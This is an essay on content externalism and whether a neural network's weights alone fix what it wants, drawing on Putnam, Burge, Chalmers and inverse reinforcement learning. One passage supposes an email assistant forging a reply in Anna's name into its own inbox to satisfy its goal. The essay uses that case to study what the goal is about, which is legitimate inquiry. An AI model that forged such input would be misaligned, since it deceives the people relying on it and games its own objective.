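# Content externalism and whether a neural network's internals alone fix what it wants

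## What does it mean for content to depend on the world outside the head?

Content externalism is the view that what a thought is about depends partly on the thinker's surroundings and history, not only on the brain. Hilary Putnam and Tyler Burge made the best-known arguments for it in the 1970s, and both were writing about humans. The same question now arises for the neural networks behind today's AI systems. A trained network is essentially a file of numbers, called weights, and someone with a complete copy can run the network on any input and record every step of the calculation. If content externalism is true of networks, that person may still lack some of the facts that determine what the network wants. This would matter to anyone who hopes to check a system's goals by inspecting the file.

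### Networks, representations and wants

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output through many steps of simple arithmetic. The input enters as a list of numbers. Each unit in the network multiplies the numbers it receives by fixed factors, called weights, adds the results and passes on a simple function of the sum. The numbers the units produce for a particular input are called activations. For example, a unit with weights 2 and −1 computes a sum of 2 from inputs of 3 and 4, and a sum of 6 from inputs of 5 and 4. Its activation changes with the input while its weights stay the same.

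Engineers train a neural network by running it on many examples, scoring its outputs, and letting a program nudge each weight in the direction that would have improved the score. The examples and the scoring rule leave no trace in the trained network except their effect on the weights. A network's internals are its weights, its activations, and its architecture, which is the layout of units and connections. They don't include its origins or its links to the outside world.

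Researchers commonly suppose that some of these internal numbers represent things. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review that spans philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, starts from the idea that a representation is a state inside an agent that has meaning or stands in for something. It counts the activation of a network's hidden units (those between input and output) as a typical candidate. Philosophers distinguish the vehicle, which is the physical or numerical state that does the representing, from the content, which is what that state represents. On a map, the printed lines are the vehicle and the layout of the land is the content.

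It is easy to confuse a representation's vehicle with its content. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, written by a philosopher for AI researchers, describes a confusion of this kind in how those researchers use the word "feature". They use it both for something in the network, such as a direction in the space of activations, and for something in the world, such as a dog's snout. Finding the units that carry a classifier's representation identifies its vehicle, but doesn't settle whether its content is dogs or only fluffy-looking things. Baker and colleagues give an example from the brain. Certain cells in the visual cortex respond when a bright patch lies next to a dark one. Such a cell carries information about an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects and an element of a texture all at once, so a correlation between the cell and the world does not by itself pick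 out one content.

Beliefs and desires have content too. Philosophers call them propositional attitudes because each combines an attitude (believing, wanting, fearing) with something that a "that" clause could spell out, as in "Ann believes that it is raining" or "Ann wants it to be the case that it rains." The content of a belief determines when the belief is true, and the content of a desire determines what would fulfil it (its satisfaction condition). Whether any present network believes or wants things as people do is a separate dispute. The question here is what gives such states their content if a network has them.

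### Putnam's Twin Earth

In *The meaning of 'meaning'*, Putnam (1975) attacked two assumptions that he thought most philosophers of language had made. The first was that knowing what a word means is being in a certain psychological state. The second was that a word's meaning determines its extension, the set of things the word is true of (for "rabbit", the set of rabbits). By a psychological state he meant a narrow one, which presupposes the existence of nothing besides the subject. Jealousy as people ordinarily understand it is not narrow, since nobody can be jealous of a rival who does not exist. Together, the assumptions imply that if two speakers are in the same narrow state, their words have the same extension. Putnam set out to describe two speakers who are in the same narrow state but whose words have different extensions.

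Putnam asks the reader to imagine a planet, Twin Earth, that matches Earth in nearly every respect, down to people who speak English. But the liquid in its lakes and seas is not H2O. It is a substance with a long, complicated formula that he shortens to XYZ. At normal temperatures and pressures nobody can tell XYZ from water. It tastes the same and quenches thirst, and the locals call it "water".

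Putnam then moves the story back to about 1750, when chemists on neither planet could have analysed the liquid. Oscar, an ordinary English speaker, lives on Earth, and his counterpart lives on Twin Earth. We may suppose they are exact duplicates in appearance, feelings, thoughts and interior monologue, so they are in the same narrow psychological state whenever they use the word "water". Yet according to Putnam, Oscar's word was true of H2O in 1750, just as it was in 1950, and his counterpart's word was true of XYZ. If so, a speaker's narrow psychological state does not determine the extension of their words. Putnam wrote, "Cut the pie any way you like, 'meanings' just ain't in the head!" He kept a version of the idea that meaning determines extension but gave up the idea that meaning is a state of the individual mind.

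Putnam's argument depends on the claim about 1750, which he defends by starting from the way people teach such words. Someone who points at a glass and says "this is water" presupposes that the liquid in it is the same liquid as most of what the community has called "water" on other occasions. Being the same liquid is a theoretical relation, and establishing whether it holds may take any amount of research. An Earth speaker in 1750 who called a glass of XYZ "water" would therefore have been mistaken, even though nobody alive could have detected the mistake.

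According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language*, Eddy Zemach objected that pointing could not have singled out H2O so long before modern chemistry, and that Putnam had merely stipulated that it did. In Zemach's favor, the result does depend on a fact about the world. If some of what Earth's speakers called "water" had turned out to be XYZ, the English word would have covered both liquids, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content*. But this helps the externalist, because Oscar's head would be the same in either case, and what his word covered would still depend on the stuff in Earth's lakes.

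A more mundane flaw in the water story is that human bodies are mostly water, so a man on a planet without H2O cannot be an exact duplicate of Oscar. Putnam's other cases avoid this problem. Suppose that only an expert can tell molybdenum pans from aluminium ones, that Twin Earth makes its pans from molybdenum, and that the two metals have swapped names there. Two speakers who know no metallurgy, one on each planet, may then be in the same internal state when they say "aluminium", but the word refers to aluminium on Earth and molybdenum on Twin Earth. Another case doesn't need a second planet to begin with. Putnam admitted that he could not tell an elm from a beech and that his concept of one was exactly the same as his concept of the other, yet his word "elm" referred only to elms.

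Putnam's argument was about words, but Colin McGinn and Burge soon pointed out that it also applies to thoughts, since people report a belief or a desire with a sentence that gives its content. If the sentence "water is wet" has different truth conditions when each of the two men says it, then the beliefs they express with it also differ.

### Burge's arthritis patient

The metal and tree cases already involve other people, because experts are the ones who can say which tree is which. *Individualism and the mental* (Burge, 1979) argues in three steps that a difference in the social environment alone can change the content of a person's thoughts.

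A man has many ordinary beliefs about arthritis. He correctly believes that he has had it in his wrists and fingers for years and that stiffening joints are a symptom. He also believes that it has spread to his thigh, and tells his doctor so. The doctor replies that this is impossible because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The patient is surprised, but he accepts the correction and asks what else might be wrong with his leg.

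Next, Burge imagines the same man in a different community. From birth until he speaks to the doctor, the man goes through the same physical events, hears and says the same word forms at the same times, feels the same pains and has the same dispositions to respond. But in this community, doctors, dictionary-makers and informed laymen use "arthritis" for various rheumatoid ailments, including the one in his thigh.

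The last step is to interpret the second situation. Nobody there has a word that means arthritis, and it is hard to see how the patient could have picked up the notion. So he does not believe that he has arthritis in his thigh. He believes something else, which may be true. His physical history is the same in both situations, but the contents of his thoughts differ. Burge adds that the patient might have died suddenly right after he spoke, so the difference cannot come from any later effect of the doctor's answer on him.

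Burge's argument reaches further than Putnam's, because it does not require the thing in question to have a hidden chemical nature. Burge gives similar cases about sofas and contracts. His argument is also easier to resist. Tim Crane, Gabriel Segal and others reply that a man who thinks arthritis can occur in the thigh does not have the concept of arthritis. He has a broader concept, called "tharthritis" in the literature, in both situations, and the situations differ only in whether that concept matches the local definition of "arthritis". The man's own conduct is evidence against this reply. If his belief had been about tharthritis, it would have been true, and he would have had no reason to give it up when the doctor quoted the definition. He gives it up because he means by "arthritis" whatever the experts mean. This readiness to defer is in his head, and his counterpart has it too, but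 the answer the experts would give is not in his head. Still, Burge never says how much a person must understand to count as having the concept, which leaves some room for Crane and Segal's reply.

### Supervenience

Both arguments have the same logical form, which philosophers state using the term "supervenience". One set of properties supervenes on another if things cannot differ in the first without differing in the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) gives the example of a perfect forger who copies an El Greco down to the last molecule. The copy and the original must have the same shape, weight and arrangement of colours, so those properties supervene on the microphysical make-up of the canvas. Being by El Greco does not, since only the original has that property. Similarly, in an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the shapes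 on a dollar bill supervene on the arrangement of the ink, but whether it is a dollar also depends on who printed it and where.

The exact thesis of content externalism is that content does not supervene on internals. Write $I(x)$ for the internals of a system $x$, described without any mention of what they are about, and $C(x)$ for the content of its states. The internalist holds that, necessarily,

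$$I(x) = I(y) \;\Rightarrow\; C(x) = C(y).$$

Externalists hold that two systems $x$ and $y$ could have the same internals but different contents, so that $I(x) = I(y)$ and $C(x) \neq C(y)$. Content is then a function of at least two things, $C(x) = f(I(x), E(x))$, where $E(x)$ is the system's surroundings and history. Internalists claim that internal duplicates must have the same content, so one possible pair with different contents is enough to refute this, and it does not matter that Twin Earth is made up.

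Supervenience is a pattern of covariation, and the pattern does not explain why it holds. Likewise, the failure of content to supervene on internals does not show which outside facts matter. Candidates include the stuff in the lakes, how a community uses its words, and how a system came to be. Donald Davidson explored the role of history with his Swampman thought experiment, about a duplicate of a man that comes into being by accident and has no past.

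### What the arguments leave standing

Internals still contribute to content, which is why $I$ remains in the formula above. The workings of their brains are why the two Oscars have a liquid in mind at all, and why they expect to be able to drink it. Thoughts can also be in the head even if their content depends on the world outside it, despite what Putnam's slogan suggests. In Davidson's example, a red patch of skin is sunburn only if the sun caused it, so an identical patch from another cause would not be sunburn, and yet sunburn is on the skin. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Burge's collected essays, *Foundations of Mind*, Burge also held that thoughts are in the head, although external reality partly determines which thoughts they are.

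Externalism still allows people to know the content of a thought. In Putnam's story, a spaceship from Earth lands on Twin Earth, and the crew analyse the liquid and report that "water" there means XYZ. Similarly, someone examining a neural network from outside can find out what a state represents by studying it together with its surroundings. Knowledge of one's own thoughts is the harder case. Paul Boghossian imagined a person who is unknowingly moved from Earth to Twin Earth. After long enough, he argued, the person's "water" thoughts would concern XYZ, and introspection would not reveal the change. Burge's answer is that a person can know that she is thinking about water without knowing the background conditions that make this thought possible. Philosophers still disagree about whether that is enough.

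According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About the Mind*, an externalist has to hold only that internals fail to fix content in some cases. That leaves room for both wide content, which depends on something outside the system, and narrow content, which internals fix on their own, so that exact duplicates must share it. A penny's shape is narrow in this sense, but its being in somebody's pocket is not. When Oscar and his twin each think "water is wet", their thoughts differ in wide content. Whether they also share a narrow content, something like "the clear drinkable stuff around here is wet", is controversial, as is what a theory of narrow content would look like.

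The main reason to want narrow content is that duplicates behave alike. Oscar and his twin both reach for the glass. Jerry Fodor argued that whatever explains the reaching must be something they share, since an object's power to cause things should not depend on where it is. An astronaut who can lift a hundred kilograms on the Moon is not necessarily stronger than a person who cannot do it on Earth, and a fair test would put both in the same place. Burge replied that scientists often sort things by what they do in their normal setting. A heart and a physically similar organ whose function is to pump waste are different organs, even if a surgeon could swap them. Both points seem right to me as far as they go. Fodor's is about the movements a system will make, and Burge's is about what the system is doing by making them.

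### The notebook is a different question

The extended mind is a different view that is also called externalism. Andy Clark and David Chalmers described Otto, a man with early Alzheimer's disease who writes useful facts in a notebook. To see an exhibition, he looks up the museum's address in the notebook and sets off for 53rd Street. Clark and Chalmers argued that the sentence in the notebook is one of Otto's beliefs because it plays the same role for him that a stored belief plays for other people. Their claim is about where the vehicles of belief are, whereas content externalism is about what gives vehicles their content, so a philosopher can accept either view and reject the other.

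A network that writes notes to a file and reads them back later illustrates the difference. Someone persuaded by Otto's case may want to count the file as part of the system. That enlarges $I(x)$, so an inspector would need a copy of the notes as well as the weights. The externalist can ask the same question about the enlarged system, because the words in the file, like Oscar's "water", may get their reference from something outside both the file and the weights.

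### How many philosophers accept it

In *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, Bourget and Chalmers collected the views of 1,785 English-speaking philosophers on 100 questions. Of the 1,514 who answered the question on mental content, 58% accepted or leaned toward externalism, 26% accepted or leaned toward internalism, and 24% gave some other answer, according to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*. Respondents could endorse more than one answer. The extended mind had less support, with 51% of 952 respondents in favour and 37% against.

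These figures measure professional opinion, much of which rests on intuitions about the stories above. Some experimental philosophers have found that such intuitions vary between cultures and doubt that they are strong evidence. The survey also included a question about what grounds intentionality, the capacity of mental states to be about things. Of the 717 who answered, 35% favoured causal or teleological accounts, on which content comes from causes or functions. Another 15% favoured accounts based on interpretation, and the other options had less support.

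## Can two identical networks want different things?

Putnam and Burge drew most of their examples from words and beliefs, but their argument applies to desires with little change. Suppose Oscar wants a glass of water. His desire is satisfied only if he gets H2O, and his Twin Earth counterpart's desire is satisfied only if he gets XYZ. If somebody secretly flew Oscar to Twin Earth and handed him a glass of the local liquid, he would drink it, stop being thirsty and think he had got what he wanted. He would be wrong, just as a collector who wants an El Greco is wrong if he is happy with a forgery. Oscar's feeling of satisfaction is a state of his head, but whether he got what he wanted also depends on what was in the glass.

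The step from belief to desire is short because both attitudes take the same contents. If $p$ is the content that there is water in the glass, then

$$\text{the desire that } p \text{ is satisfied} \iff p \iff \text{the belief that } p \text{ is true}.$$

So any difference in surroundings that changes when "water" beliefs are true also changes what would satisfy "water" desires.

If beliefs are wide, desires should be too, because the two have to combine to give someone a reason to act. Oscar wants water, believes that the glass contains water, and reaches for the glass. Suppose "water" meant H2O in his belief, but his desire was narrow, so that he and his twin both wanted some clear drinkable stuff. He would then need a further belief connecting the two before he had a reason to reach. People do sometimes want anything drinkable, but that is a different desire from wanting water.

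### Anna and the simulator

Suppose two copies of one trained language model run as email assistants, each with the instruction "get Anna to reply". The live copy's emails go to Anna, a real person. The test copy's emails go to a simulator, a program a tester wrote to imitate such a person's replies. By luck or by the tester's design, the simulator returns exactly the text that Anna does, so both copies receive the same sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words).

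Given the same weights and input, the copies have the same activations. Language models usually pick each next token partly at random, but if the copies draw the same random numbers, they also write the same emails. This makes them twin networks. Putnam had to imagine Oscar's duplicate, but an engineer can make a twin network by copying a file.

The live copy's goal is satisfied only if Anna herself replies, so a message forged in her name would not count. It is less clear what would satisfy the test copy's goal. Perhaps nothing would, because there is no Anna, as when a child writes to Father Christmas. Or perhaps "Anna" has become a name for the simulated correspondent, and the program's reply satisfies the goal. If the tester modelled the simulator on a real colleague called Anna, the test copy's goal may instead be about her, even though its emails cannot reach her. In that case, if she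 is also the Anna the live copy is writing to, the two copies want the same thing.

An internalist can reply that both copies want only for text resembling a reply from Anna to appear in their input, a goal they would share and both achieve. Some networks may well have goals like this, but we can investigate whether a given network does. Suppose the email tool also lets a copy write a message into its own inbox under Anna's name. A network that wanted only the text would have good reason to do this, since it is quick and always works. If the network instead keeps writing to Anna, and has no separate aversion to forgery, then its goal concerns something beyond its own inputs. Twin networks must make the same choice here, so their shared internals could settle that the goal is about someone outside the inbox without settling who that is.

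None of this shows that a present-day model wants Anna to reply in the way a person would want it. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, divide that question into whether language models have internal representations of the world and whether they have stable dispositions to act. They find strong evidence for the representations and call the evidence on dispositions inconclusive. They propose a model's activations, rather than its weights, as the states that might refer to things. The Anna example fits this, because the instruction introduces this particular Anna and the weights need not contain anything about her.

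### Names, indexicals and kinds

Which outside facts matter depends on the words in the goal. "Anna" is a name, and a name refers to a particular person or thing because somebody once gave the name to that person or thing and others passed it on. The instruction doesn't describe this Anna well enough to distinguish her from the many others, but it doesn't need to. She is the Anna whom the person typing the instruction had in mind, which is a fact about that person and not about the network.

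Indexicals are words such as "I", "here", "now" and "my user", whose reference depends on who uses them, where and when. They can give twins different wants even more easily than names can, since the twins need neither a simulator nor a second planet. A company that serves a thousand customers with one model is in effect running a thousand copies, each with its own user. If two customers type the same words and the random numbers match, their copies are exact twins, but "my user" in "help my user" refers to a different customer in each. In one sense both copies want the same thing, as two children do when each wants her own mother to come home. David Kaplan called the shared part of an indexical's meaning its character, a rule that takes a situation to a referent. But the copies' wants are satisfied by different events, since helping one customer doesn't help the other.

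"Water", "gold" and "tiger" are kind terms, whose reference goes back to samples, as in Putnam's story. The two email assistants can't differ over such terms, because a single training run on Earth's text produced them both. To get a difference, engineers on Twin Earth would have to train a network on their own planet's writings. Suppose that nobody on either planet has yet written down a chemical formula, so the two planets' texts match letter for letter. With the same starting numbers and the same procedure, both networks would end up with the same weights. If both then had the goal "keep the tank full of water", the Earth network's goal would call for H2O and the other's for XYZ.

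The same is true of "human" if it names a biological species. The inhabitants of Twin Earth might look and act like people here but have different ancestors and a different biochemistry. A network they trained to protect "humans" would have a goal about them, not about the people of Earth.

### How exposed is a goal?

These examples suggest that some goals depend on the surroundings much more than others. Chalmers, in *Twenty-First Excursus*, gives a test for individual words that helps to sort these goals. An expression is Twin-Earthable if a speaker could use it nondeferentially while a twin's corresponding use had a different extension. "Water" is Twin-Earthable and "zero" is not. Chalmers's twins have the same functional organisation, functional state and conscious experiences, though the last condition adds nothing if networks have no experiences. Twins don't have to match atom for atom,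 which suits networks, because two copies can run the same calculation on different chips.

The condition about deference excludes Burge's cases. A speaker uses a word deferentially when its referent depends on how other people use it, as the patient did with "arthritis". Chalmers thinks that almost any word, arguably even "zero", can differ in referent between twins who defer to different communities, so a test that allowed deference would count almost every word as Twin-Earthable. With deference excluded, names and natural kind terms are still Twin-Earthable, but Chalmers sees no reason to extend Putnam's argument to the core uses of "friend", "action", "conscious", "cause", "two" or "and".

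The same test works for goals. A goal is exposed to the extent that the corresponding goal in a twin network could be satisfied under different conditions.

| Goal | Exposure | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Output a prime number | Very low | "Prime" and "number" belong with "two" and "zero". Nothing in the surroundings could stop 7 from being prime. |
| Win this chess game | Low, except for "this" | The rules determine what counts as a win, and a game against a simulator is still chess. "This" picks out a different game for each copy. |
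| Be a good friend to my user | Medium | "Friend" is not Twin-Earthable, but "my user" is whoever is at the other end. |
| Get Anna to reply | High | The name refers to one particular person, and the same internals are compatible with many Annas or none. |
| Keep the tank full of water | High | What counts as water depends on the samples behind the word. |
| Protect humans | High | As a species term, "human" depends on which creatures the word was first used for, and a simulated human may not count. |

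The goal "protect humans" is less open to Twin Earth cases if "human" is shorthand for any conscious being that someone could harm, because "conscious" is one of the words that resist such cases. The goal would still be somewhat open to them. Chalmers points out that even if no word in "the only conscious being" is Twin-Earthable, two twins who were each alone in their own universe would use the phrase for different beings, namely themselves.

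The low rating for prime numbers is also open to an objection. A language model learned all its words by imitating other people's text, so one could argue that it defers to other people about the meaning of every word, including "prime". Chalmers considers the similar suggestion that every human utterance is deferential. He rejects it, but offers those who accept it a fallback, which is to compare twins who live in twin communities. On that version, meanings that pass the test are fixed by the internals of a whole community rather than those of a single speaker. For a network that defers about every word, then, even "output a prime number" would depend on a factor outside the weights, though one less variable than an email connection. A network that can work out that 91 is not prime has a better claim to understand the word for itself than one that only repeats sentences from textbooks.

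Justin Fisher raises a more radical worry, which Chalmers also discusses. Fisher imagines a species, the pulselings, that evolved under cosmic rays arriving in pulses every hundredth of a second, and whose brains need the pulses to work. Another species evolved without pulses, and its brains work only without them. For a moment, a member of each species could have physically identical brains while one is driving down a road and the other is playing a saxophone. If so, a momentary physical state doesn't even fix what its owner means by "and". Chalmers grants this, and requires twins to share their local dispositions too, meaning which internal state each tends to go into next. Similarly, software that fed the same file of weights through a different arrangement of units would compute something different, so a network's internals have to include its architecture.

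### Do a language model's words refer to anything?

All of this assumes that something in a language model can be about Anna. Many researchers deny it. Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, retells a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller about a superintelligent octopus that learns English by eavesdropping on people on land. It learns to use "coconut" perfectly, but it has never been on land and can't connect the word to coconuts, so Bender and Koller conclude that it doesn't know what the word means. They hold that the same is true of a model trained only on text. If they are right, neither copy has a goal about Anna, because neither has a goal about anything beyond text.

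Baggio and Murphy defend an internalist position in *On the referential capacity of language models*. Internalists can accept that a model's words stand in inferential relations to one another while denying that they refer to anything. Identical networks share all these relations, so "get Anna to reply" would have the same content in both. But on this view, neither network would have any aims about actual humans, including the aim of protecting them.

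Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen gave the externalist answer in 2024, in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* They argued that a model's inputs are words with natural histories, not just strings of symbols. A word's natural history is the causal and historical links between a community's use of the word and the thing it refers to. In one of their examples, as Ostertag reports it in *Language Models and Externalism*, a man called Luke reads an article consisting of the single sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and repeats it. The sentence is false, since Gödel proved this, and it is all Luke has ever heard about Peano, but he is still talking about Peano. If reference requires so little, a model's lack of experience and reliable beliefs doesn't rule it out.

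The twin networks both learned "water" from the same text, written on Earth, so both use it for H2O, even if one is later connected to a simulator. They also learned "my user" from that text, but the phrase refers to whoever is using the copy now. So the two copies can mean the same thing by "water" and still differ over whom they are supposed to help. An externalist about networks doesn't have to say that each new connection changes every part of a goal.

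Ostertag replied in 2025 that a word's natural history doesn't settle what it refers to. He relies on the idea that explaining something means explaining why it is so rather than otherwise, by pointing to a difference between the two cases. The history of "water" on Earth explains why the word refers to H2O rather than XYZ, because that history includes H2O and not XYZ. But it doesn't explain why the word refers to H2O rather than oxygen, because wherever people came across H2O they also came across oxygen. Ostertag considers whether deference to chemists would settle the matter and finds that chemists use the word in different ways. One who asks for more warm water to keep a reaction at temperature means something looser than one whose experiment is sensitive to isotopes.

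This objection does less damage to the comparison between twins than to Mandelkern and Linzen's wider claim. The comparison asks why one network's word refers to one thing and the other's to something else, and Ostertag accepts that history can answer questions of that form, but he denies that history alone makes the words refer. The Anna case has the same gap. The chain that leads back to Anna also leads back to her mailbox. If she is on holiday and the mailbox sends an automatic reply, we can't tell from the history of her name whether the live copy got what it wanted.

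The network's use of the name might settle that. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, accepts the externalist point about inherited reference but argues that a historical chain leaves out how the reference guides a model's behaviour. Human speakers associate a name with descriptions, inferences, typical uses and ways of correcting mistakes, which Rhee calls a referential profile. Training turns the traces of these profiles in human text into numerical structure, and Rhee argues that any reference a model has would be derivative and would rely on this structure. If the live copy's activations represent Anna as someone who takes holidays, forgets things and changes her mind, that would be a reason to say that its goal concerns a woman and not an email account. The test copy has the same profile. On this view, the internals narrow the goal down to a person of a certain sort, and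 the surroundings determine which person, if there is one.

### Whether reference needs an intention

The other main objection to Mandelkern and Linzen comes from the theory they build on. Saul Kripke, whose account of names many externalists follow, held that people who pick up a name must intend to use it with the same reference as the person they got it from. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and decides to give the name to a pet aardvark doesn't meet this condition. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) makes this point against Mandelkern and Linzen. Externalism implies that speakers can refer to something without knowing its nature or how their word came to refer to it, but it doesn't follow that they can do so without intending to refer to anything. Ostertag agrees that Kripke's account requires the intention. He concedes that a model's words could in principle refer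 if models have such intentions, or if reference doesn't require deference to others' use, but he doubts that either condition holds.

Koch assumes for the sake of argument that models have no mental states, and tries to show that their words refer anyway. People mostly use names automatically, so not every use can require its own intention. It is enough that the speaker doesn't intend to depart from what the name meant before. When someone first learns a name, though, something has to tie their future use to other people's past use. In humans an intention does this, and in a language model training does it, by adjusting the network until it uses words as people used them in the training text. Kripke required the learner to intend to keep a name's reference in order to exclude cases like someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark. Koch argues that training excludes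 such cases too. That seems right for words in common use, although Koch notes that engineers could train a system to depart from human usage, so the tie holds only because of how they in fact build these models.

Koch extends the argument to what Christian Nimtz calls paradigm terms, which apply to whatever is relevantly the same as some sample. Besides "water" and "gold", these plausibly include social terms such as "money" and "point guard". So Koch, too, would say that "water" refers to the same thing in both copies. A name that a person types into a chat can keep its reference there, but Koch adds that most chatbots don't train on what users type, so the reference doesn't carry over to other chats. Two simultaneous chats with the same model can therefore be about different people named Anna.

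However, Koch's conclusion is about words rather than desires. The live copy's emails could mention Anna even if the copy had no desires, as a printed letter does. To conclude that the copy has a desire about Anna, one must also assume that it has desires and that their content follows the words in which somebody stated the goal. The second assumption is reasonable when the goal came as a written instruction, but much less secure when training instilled the goal without anyone putting it into words.

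Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, defend the idea that even a model's novel text can take its meaning from human text, but they think that new names coined by a model are a problem for this idea. Suppose each email assistant calls its correspondence "Project Heron" and aims to finish Project Heron by Friday. No human has used the name this way, so the assistants could not have inherited its meaning. If the name refers to anything, it refers to one email thread when the live copy uses it and to another when the test copy does.

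### Externalism without the human parts

Cappelen and Dever's *Making AI Intelligible* (2021) starts with an imaginary network, SmartCredit, that produces credit scores rather than sentences. It gives a loan applicant, Lucie, a score of 550, and she asks what makes that number an assessment of her creditworthiness. The bank shows her the network's ten layers of 128 units, its roughly 150,000 weighted connections, and every step of the calculation in her case, but she finds none of it illuminating. How the system was made does bear on her question. Its programmers trained it on millions of old cases until its scores came close to those that human assessors had given.

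Cappelen and Dever conclude that externalism is the right kind of theory for AI systems, but that the existing versions are modelled too closely on people. Kripke's refers to speakers' intentions, and others refer to beliefs. Cappelen and Dever propose a method they call anthropocentric abstraction, which takes such a theory, removes whatever is peculiar to human communication, and keeps a more general pattern that other systems could also fit. They later argue, in *Going Whole Hog* (2025), that ChatGPT is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent. If that is true, less would need to be removed from the existing theories.

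Their method leaves open which theory to start from, and the choice affects whom the test copy's goal is about. Suppose again that the tester based the simulator on Anna in accounts. On Kripke's theory, the name's reference depends on the chain that runs through the person who typed it, so the test copy's goal is about Anna in accounts. Gareth Evans proposed instead that a name refers to the dominant causal source of the information a speaker associates with it. Koch suggests that in a language model this information could be the stored statistics about the words that surround the name. For an Anna who first appears in an email thread, the nearest equivalent is the information the thread has put into the activations, and in the test copy most of that came from the simulator. On Evans's theory, then, the test copy's goal is about the simulated Anna, and the program's first answer satisfies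 it.

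## How does the goal read from a policy change with the environment?

Each email assistant had a goal that somebody had put into words, "get Anna to reply", but many networks are never given one. If a network that steers a robot wants anything, it acquired the want from a scoring rule in training, and an inspector may have to infer it from the network's behavior. Engineers have a formal method for this. It represents the environment as a separate term in an equation, so we can change the environment, keep the network fixed, and see whether the inferred goal changes.

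### From behaviour to reward

The method takes its vocabulary from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by acting and receiving scores. A state is a situation the agent can be in, such as a position in a maze, and an action is something it can do there. The dynamics give the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. A reward function assigns numbers to outcomes, higher for better ones, and serves as a formal stand-in for a goal. A policy gives the probability that the agent takes each action, given what it observes.

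A network's internals fix its policy but not the environment's dynamics. Given an observation, the policy outputs probabilities, say 0.7 for pressing the left-hand button and 0.3 for the right-hand one. Most goals concern what happens after the network presses a button, and that depends on the wiring behind the button, which is part of the dynamics.

Ordinary reinforcement learning searches for a good policy given a reward function and the environment's dynamics, while inverse reinforcement learning takes the policy and dynamics as given and searches for a reward function that would make the policy sensible. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the examples of a psychologist who wants to know what motivates a mouse and a marketer who watches people use a website.

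Working backwards requires an assumption about how rewards turn into choices. A common one is that the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its expected reward:

$$\pi(a) = \frac{\exp(\mathbb{E}[r \mid a])}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\mathbb{E}[r \mid a'])}.$$

An agent like this usually takes the better of two options, with odds that depend on how much better it is. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, explain that an agent behaves this way if it maximises its reward plus a bonus for keeping its choices random. The weight on the bonus, often called the temperature, controls how random its choices are. The formula above uses a temperature of 1.

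### One network, several environments

Consider an agent that makes a single choice, after which the episode ends in one of two cells, L or R. A network picks action 1 with probability 0.731 and action 2 with probability 0.269. If we divide one probability by the other, the denominators cancel, and the logarithm of the result is

$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid 1] - \mathbb{E}[r \mid 2] = \ln\frac{0.731}{0.269} = 1.$$

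So whatever action 1 leads to is worth one unit more than whatever action 2 leads to. This is all we can learn from the network's own numbers. To find out which cell it prefers, we have to know where the actions lead.

In environment A, action 1 leads to L and action 2 leads to R, so $r(L) - r(R) = 1$ and the network appears to want L. Environment B has the controls the other way round. There, $r(R) - r(L) = 1$, and the same network appears to want R. In environment C the controls work as in A, except that each action misfires with probability 0.25 and sends the agent to the other cell. Action 1 then reaches L three times in four and action 2 reaches it one time in four, which gives

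$$(0.75 - 0.25)\,(r(L) - r(R)) = 1,$$

so the difference is 2. The network appears to want L twice as much as it did in A, although it received the same input and returned the same probabilities in all three environments, and nobody touched its weights.

More generally, if action 1 ends in L with probability $p$ and action 2 ends in L with probability $q$, then $(p - q)(r(L) - r(R)) = 1$. The table applies this equation to several environments.

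| Environment | $p$ | $q$ | Inferred $r(L) - r(R)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: controls work | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C: each action misfires 25% of the time | 0.75 | 0.25 | 2 |
| Each action misfires 45% of the time | 0.55 | 0.45 | 10 |
| Each action misfires 50% of the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | No solution |
| B: controls swapped | 0 | 1 | −1 |

At a misfire rate of 50%, the equation becomes 0 = 1. Both buttons do the same thing, so no difference in the cells' values could explain a preference for one button.

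The changes in size are less certain than the change of sign, because they depend on the temperature staying at 1. A network with a temperature of 0.5 that cared about L exactly as much as in A would also pick action 1 with probability 0.731 in C. But no positive temperature turns a preference for L into a preference for R.

The calculation also assumes that rewards belong to cells. Suppose instead that the network gets one unit of reward for pressing button 1, wherever that takes it. This reward fits every row of the table, including the one that has no solution when rewards belong to cells. It also doesn't vary with the environment, so an internalist may welcome it. But it is a goal about the network's own output, similar to the email assistant's goal of having certain text appear in its inbox, and it makes the network indifferent to where it ends up.

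### A different goal or a mistaken belief?

Someone who had watched the network in A before it moved to B could reasonably say that it still wants L and is pressing the button that used to lead there. Similarly, a hotel guest who wants cold water can scald himself because he is wrong about which tap is which.

This reading has a simple algebraic form. What an agent chooses depends on where it takes its actions to lead, so the probabilities in the equation should strictly be the agent's own estimates, $\hat p$ and $\hat q$:

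$$(\hat p - \hat q)\,(r(L) - r(R)) = 1.$$

The policy determines only the product of a belief term and a desire term, so different combinations of beliefs and desires can produce the same policy. In B, an agent that wants R and understands its controls has a value of −1 for both terms. An agent that wants L and thinks it is still in A has a value of 1 for both, so it presses button 1 equally often. Inverse reinforcement learning gets a single answer by substituting the true dynamics for the agent's beliefs, in effect assuming that the agent isn't mistaken about them.

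This gives the internalist some support, since the network's beliefs about its controls are presumably somewhere in its internals. If so, perhaps an inspector could read $\hat p$ and $\hat q$ there without looking at the real wiring. Theorists have shown that sufficiently capable agents must contain a model of their surroundings, but this doesn't settle whether an inspector can use that model in place of the surroundings to read the goal.

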